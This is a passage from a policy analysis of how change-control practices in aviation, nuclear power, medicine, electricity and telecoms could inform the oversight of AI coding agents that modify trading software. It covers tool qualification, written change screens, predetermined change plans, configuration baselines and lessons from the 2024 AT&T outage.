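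The better course is to keep the duties technology-neutral and explain how they apply to agents in guidance, which a supervisor can revise within months. Many of the safeguards agents need can be written without mentioning agents. For example, a rule that nobody may change the limits on their own code, or write the only tests for it, would have been just as sensible for human programmers in 2017.

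Neutral duties are not enough for faults that many firms share, because they apply to one firm at a time. A broker can fulfil all of them without knowing that 29 others have made the same mistake. Only an exchange or a supervisor can see that several firms have the same fault, so one of them would need a duty to collect reports of such faults and warn everybody else.

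## Change control in aviation, nuclear power, medicine, electricity and telecoms

Supervisors who want to explain how the trading rules apply to coding agents can borrow from aviation, nuclear power, medicine, electricity and telecoms, where engineers and regulators have spent decades deciding who may change dangerous software and what checks are needed. Each industry has a method that would fill a gap in the trading rules, though it would need to be adapted.

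### Aviation: qualify the tool or verify its output

Aircraft makers usually show that their software is safe by following DO-178C, a standard from the industry body RTCA. It sorts software by how severe the effects of a failure could be, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor). For tools that help write or check this software, both the FAA's *AC 20-115D* and its European equivalent, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, refer to section 12.2 of the standard.

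*FTP 1055 Rev 3*, a paper on tool qualification, says that under that section a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes and nobody verifies its output. AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* explains that the output must go through the standard's own verification process, so a quick look by a developer isn't enough. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes DO-178C as requiring qualification to provide at least as much confidence as the process the tool replaces.

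The strictness of the qualification depends on the software's level and on what the tool could get wrong. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, summarises the five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The second column applies them to a coding agent.

| What the tool could do | How a coding agent might do it | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the software | Writes the code | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
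| Miss an error, where the maker also relies on the tool to drop another check | Writes tests that replace a human review | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | Writes extra tests | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

DO-330, the supplement on tools, contains the requirements for each level. It closely resembles DO-178 because its drafters started from that standard, according to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215*. Qualifying a tool at the top level is therefore similar to developing aircraft software. The tool's developer writes down what the tool must do, traces its code to those requirements and tests it against them.

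A general-purpose coding agent would be very hard to qualify this way. It accepts almost any request in ordinary language, so nobody can list everything it must do. Its behaviour depends on billions of parameters set by training, and no engineer can trace one of them to a requirement. It may also answer the same request differently the next day, and its supplier may replace the model before qualification is finished.

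An aircraft maker can still use an agent if it fully verifies what the agent writes. Compilers often remain unqualified because their output is verified too. The maker saves time writing the code but not checking it.

A trading rule based on this principle would let an agent replace a check only if the firm verifies the agent's output in another way or shows that the agent is at least as reliable as the check. Suppose a broker's human reviewers catch 60% of faults, and the broker wants to replace them with an AI reviewer. If the AI catches at least 37 of 50 planted faults, the broker can be about 95% confident that its true detection rate is above 60%. The planted faults should include misreadings of the specification, since an AI reviewer is likely to misread it in the same way as the agent that wrote the code.

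The full aviation process is too slow for most trading software, because a broker can't spend months verifying a router change that its customers want next week. But the broker could qualify small, fixed tools and leave the agent unqualified. A proof checker is a good example, because it does one well-defined job and always gives the same answer for the same input.

### Nuclear power: explain why a change needs no approval

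A US nuclear plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers have evaluated. Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear rules (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*) lets the operator make many changes to what the report describes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The operator first decides whether the work counts as a change. It does if it affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. The operator then checks the change against eight criteria. If the change meets any of them, or requires new technical specifications in the licence, the operator needs a licence amendment before making it.

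A broker would need its own safety analysis before it could use a similar screen. The analysis would list the failures the broker has considered and the controls that limit each one. The table applies the eight criteria to the router's new midpoint order, assuming that the router has passed tests for rejected replacements.

| Nuclear criterion, shortened | Question for the broker | Answer |
|---|---|---|
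| Known accident becomes more frequent | Will the router duplicate customers' orders more often? | No |
| Important equipment more likely to malfunction | Is the order tracker more likely to lose count? | No |
| Known accident has worse consequences | Could a runaway router lose more money? | No, the exposure cap stays the same |
| Malfunction has worse consequences | Would a failed order tracker do more damage? | No, for the same reason |
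| New type of accident | Could something happen that nobody has analysed? | Yes, an order's price can now move after the router has sent it |
| Malfunction has a new result | Would a familiar malfunction have a new effect? | Yes, if the price feed fails, live orders follow prices the router can't see |
| Limit on a barrier to radiation exceeded or altered | Does any trading limit change? | No, if each order has a maximum price that the price collar can check |
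| New method of evaluation | Does the firm need a different way to test? | Yes, a replay of public quotes doesn't show hidden midpoint orders |

A yes to any one criterion would require approval, and this change has three. Few people would have guessed that from its size. The fifth and sixth criteria are especially useful for agents' work because they concern new kinds of failure, which a single line of code can cause.

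Financial regulators could not decide on referred changes as the NRC does. If 400 firms each referred six changes a week and each change took 20 hours to assess, the regulators would need almost 1,400 full-time examiners. A firm's own risk function could make these decisions instead.

The most useful part of the nuclear rule for trading is that the operator must keep a written evaluation of why each change that passed the screen needed no amendment, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. RTS 6 requires a record of material changes but no explanation of why the others were minor. If a broker's agent had to draft answers to the nuclear rule's eight questions for each change, the person checking a sample of minor changes could test the reasons for each classification as well as the classification itself.

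The main obstacle is the safety analysis, which would take a trading firm months to write and would need constant updating. The nuclear rule also treats the safety report as already including earlier changes, so the operator compares each change with the latest version of the plant. Unless the operator also compares changes with a fixed baseline, many minimal increases in risk could add up, which matters more when changes are frequent.

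### Medicine: approve future changes in advance

The maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain future changes when it authorises the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. They are optional and can cover any type of device, according to the webinar *Final Guidance* (FDA, 2025).

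The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write such a plan for devices that contain AI. The plan describes the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. An August 2025 version replaced this guidance and kept the three parts.

The 2024 guidance recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. One suitable change is to accept the same kind of input from a new source, such as images from another model of scanner. The FDA suggests setting boundaries for changes that software will install automatically. If a change fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and not release the change. Departing from the plan would generally make the device illegal to sell, and changing the plan usually requires another authorisation.

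These plans are for AI inside a device, but they would also suit a coding agent with a narrow, repetitive job. Market data handlers are a good candidate. They translate each exchange's price messages into the firm's own format, and they need an update whenever an exchange revises its messages. A plan for an agent that maintains them might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Allowed changes | Support a new version of a message format that the exchange has published; add a similar feed from an exchange the firm already uses |
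| Excluded changes | New asset classes; any edit to trading logic, limits or the plan's tests |
| Testing | Replay recorded messages and the exchange's test feed; compare every price and size with the output of a separate decoder that the agent can't edit |
| Criteria for passing | No mismatches in 50 million messages; at least 1,000 examples of each message type; delay no more than 5% above the previous version or the originally approved one |
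| Release | Outside trading hours, through a fixed script, after running beside the old handler for a day |
| If a test fails | Record the failure, keep the old version and call a named person |
| Main risks | Prices in the wrong units, missing messages and outdated prices; a separate program compares prices across exchanges |

The limit on delay uses two baselines because the FDA recommends comparing a modified device with both the original and the last modified version. Using both baselines prevents the drift that the nuclear rule may allow.

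If none of the 50 million messages shows a mismatch, the firm can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about one in 17 million. A handler that processes 500 million messages a day could still get about 30 wrong. Rare messages are a bigger concern, since five ordinary days might contain only a few trading halts. The firm would have to generate most of the 1,000 halt messages from the exchange's manual, and someone other than the agent should check them.

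Many handler updates would probably be material, so in the EU and the UK a person would still have to review them unless regulators amended Article 11 of RTS 6. A US exchange has more freedom and could present the plan as one of its internal controls.

Trading firms would also have little reason to write these plans unless they got something in return. Device makers write them to avoid later submissions to the FDA, but trading firms don't normally need a regulator's approval for a software change. A regulator could offer to accept fewer individual reviews for narrow, well-tested changes if the firm gave it the plan and the record of failed tests.

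### Electricity: record what should be running

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the power grid. One of them, CIP-010, covers configuration changes. Version 4, which took effect in 2022, requires companies with high- or medium-impact systems to keep a baseline configuration of those systems. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware, the installed commercial, open-source and custom software, the open network ports and the security patches.

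The company must authorise and document any change that deviates from the baseline, and update the baseline within 30 days of completing the change. It must also check that the change hasn't weakened its security controls. For high-impact systems, it must test the change beforehand where technically feasible, look for deviations from the baseline at least every 35 days, and investigate any that were unauthorised.

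A change record shows only what a firm meant to install, but the firm can use a baseline to check what is actually there. Checking every 35 days would be too infrequent for trading. Knight Capital's losses came five days after it began installing its new code, and a broker whose agents make 200 changes a week would make 1,000 in 35 days. Such a broker should check every server before the market opens each day.

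CIP-010 is mainly a security standard, so it is a useful addition to release checks but can't replace tests of what the code does. It is easier to apply than the aviation or nuclear methods because a trading firm's release system already holds most of the information it requires.

### Telecoms: what a missed review cost AT&T

At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the company's US mobile network during routine maintenance. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration, but nobody did. Three minutes later, every AT&T mobile customer in the country lost voice and 5G data service.

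According to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), the error spread to other equipment, and the network automatically went into "protect mode", which disconnected all devices to contain it. AT&T needed almost two hours to reverse the change. Full recovery took at least 12 hours, because so many phones tried to register again that they overwhelmed the registration systems.

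| Effect | Size |
|---|---|
| Devices affected | More than 125 million |
| Voice calls blocked | More than 92 million |
| Emergency calls that failed | More than 25,000 |
| Time from the change to the outage | 3 minutes |
| Time to reverse the change | Almost 2 hours |
| Time to restore full service | At least 12 hours |

Besides the missing review, the FCC blamed poor testing before and after installation, weak controls over who could approve changes to the core network, and a lack of ways to limit the damage. The review was the easiest of these safeguards, and AT&T already required it. In a later notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (FCC, 2024), the FCC's staff concluded that AT&T could probably have prevented the outage or reduced its effects.

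Digital Trends reported that AT&T added technical controls within two days and that the FCC had referred the case to its enforcement staff. Verizon had recently paid $1.05 million over an outage in December 2022. The same penalty for AT&T would have been about one cent per blocked call, so fines like this give companies only a weak reason to review changes. A release system that rejects any change without a recorded review is more dependable.

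The slow recovery suggests testing whether an exchange can handle all its members reconnecting and resending their orders at once when it restarts after a failure. Trading rules don't clearly require this test. If 300 members each send 5,000 orders within a minute, the exchange receives 25,000 messages a second. A small exchange whose past peak was 10,000 a second could pass the EU's test at twice that rate, 20,000, and still fail when it restarts.

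A reporting system like the FCC's could also help with faults that several trading firms share. Mobile companies must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering a large outage and send a final report within 30 days. The FCC presumes these reports are confidential but can publish the lessons, as it did here. Trading firms would be more willing to report faults on those terms. However, mobile companies only have to report outages that last at least 30 minutes and affect enough users. A trading version should also cover serious faults that firms find before any harm occurs, such as a misread rule about trading halts.

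### What the FDA has said about AI-generated work

In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small drug maker in Michigan (FDA, 2026). The company had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records, and hadn't reviewed them properly. It had also sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. When inspectors pointed out the missing validation, the company replied that it hadn't known validation was required because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

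The FDA wrote that if the company resumed production, an authorised person from its quality unit would have to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The FDA based this on existing manufacturing rules, which don't mention AI. A financial supervisor could similarly use an enforcement case to explain how an RTS 6 duty applies to agents.

The letter concerned manufacturing documents, not software. The inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, so the company would have been in serious trouble even if it had not used AI. The FDA clearly demanded human review, but the letter does not indicate how closely a person would have to read thousands of lines of code.

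In August, the FDA began asking for comments on generative AI in medical devices. One of its questions is whether agents need more oversight when they act over many steps, use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also concerned that such devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual tests. That concern applies less to ordinary software written by an agent, because the finished program follows fixed rules whether or not the agent does.

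The consultancy Innolitics argues that the FDA's existing rules can accommodate AI-written code. In *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), it points out that the FDA reviews the requirements, risk analysis and test evidence, and never sees the code. In its view, compliance depends on the evidence around the code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions, so it benefits if companies believe this. The argument is reasonable for devices but only partly applies to trading, because no outside reviewer normally examines a broker's evidence before a release.

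### How the industries compare

The entries on pace and harm are rough judgements, and each industry includes exceptions.

| Industry | Typical pace of software change | Can the harm be undone? | Who approves a change beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Months to years | Not after a crash | The regulator, for significant changes |
| Nuclear power | Months to years | Not after a serious release of radiation | The regulator, if a change meets one of the criteria |
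| Medicine | Weeks to years | Often not for an injured patient | The regulator, for significant changes or a plan that covers them |
| Electricity | Weeks to months | Power returns, but a blackout can cause lasting harm | The company |
| Telecoms | Daily | Service returns, but missed emergency calls can't be made up | The company |
| Trading | Daily | Firms can compensate customers but can rarely undo trades | The firm |

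Regulators approve changes in advance mainly where changes are slow and mistakes can kill people. Trading is closest to telecoms on all three measures, so a broker can probably learn more from AT&T's outage than from aircraft certification.

Trading limits also weaken the case for requiring a regulator to approve changes in advance. If prior approval stopped one disaster per 10,000 changes and the delay cost a firm $20,000 per change, stopping one disaster would cost $200 million. That would be worthwhile if the disaster cost $460 million, as Knight's did, but not if a working exposure cap kept the loss to $2.5 million. A nuclear plant can't cap the harm from a serious accident so cheaply.

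From this comparison, the written reasons from nuclear power and the baseline from electricity seem the best practices to adopt first, because both improve a firm's own decisions without making it wait for a regulator. Predetermined plans could come next, starting with narrow jobs such as work on data handlers. Tool qualification is the hardest to adopt in full, although its principle about replacing checks would be easy to write into guidance.

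### What other industries could learn from trading

Nuclear reactors can shut themselves down, and power grids have long had relays that disconnect faulty lines, so automatic safeguards did not originate in trading. Trading's more useful contribution is to limit how much newly released software can do, regardless of its code, and to raise the limit as the software proves reliable.

AT&T's network had no effective limit of this kind. If the company had divided the network into 50 equal, isolated regions and changed one first, the same error might have affected 2.5 million devices instead of 125 million. Isolation would be expensive for equipment that serves the whole country, and some faults would still cross between regions. But a company that lets agents change its network several times a night has more reason to pay for isolation than one that makes a few changes by hand.

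Medical devices could use similar limits. A hospital might install new software on five infusion pumps before updating the other 500, while a separate controller caps the dose each pump can deliver per hour. The agent that maintains the pumps' software shouldn't be able to edit that cap. The maker could also compare how often the cap blocks a dose before and after each update, as trading firms can do with blocked orders. A sudden rise would be an early sign of a fault, even if no patient had been harmed.

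Kill switches are harder to transfer because they make sense only when stopping is safer than continuing. That is usually true of a faulty trading algorithm but not of an aircraft in flight or a ventilator, and a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. AT&T's protect mode worked much like a kill switch, and it blocked emergency calls because it disconnected everyone.

Some AT&T customers could still reach emergency services because their phones had connected to another company's network, but phones that stayed connected to AT&T's towers couldn't. A better shutdown might have made the towers release those phones so they could look for another network. The equivalent in trading is to send customers' orders through a second broker while the router is off. Where no substitute exists, as with a ventilator, the designers need a simpler program that takes over and keeps the patient breathing,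 and the coding agent should have no access to that program.
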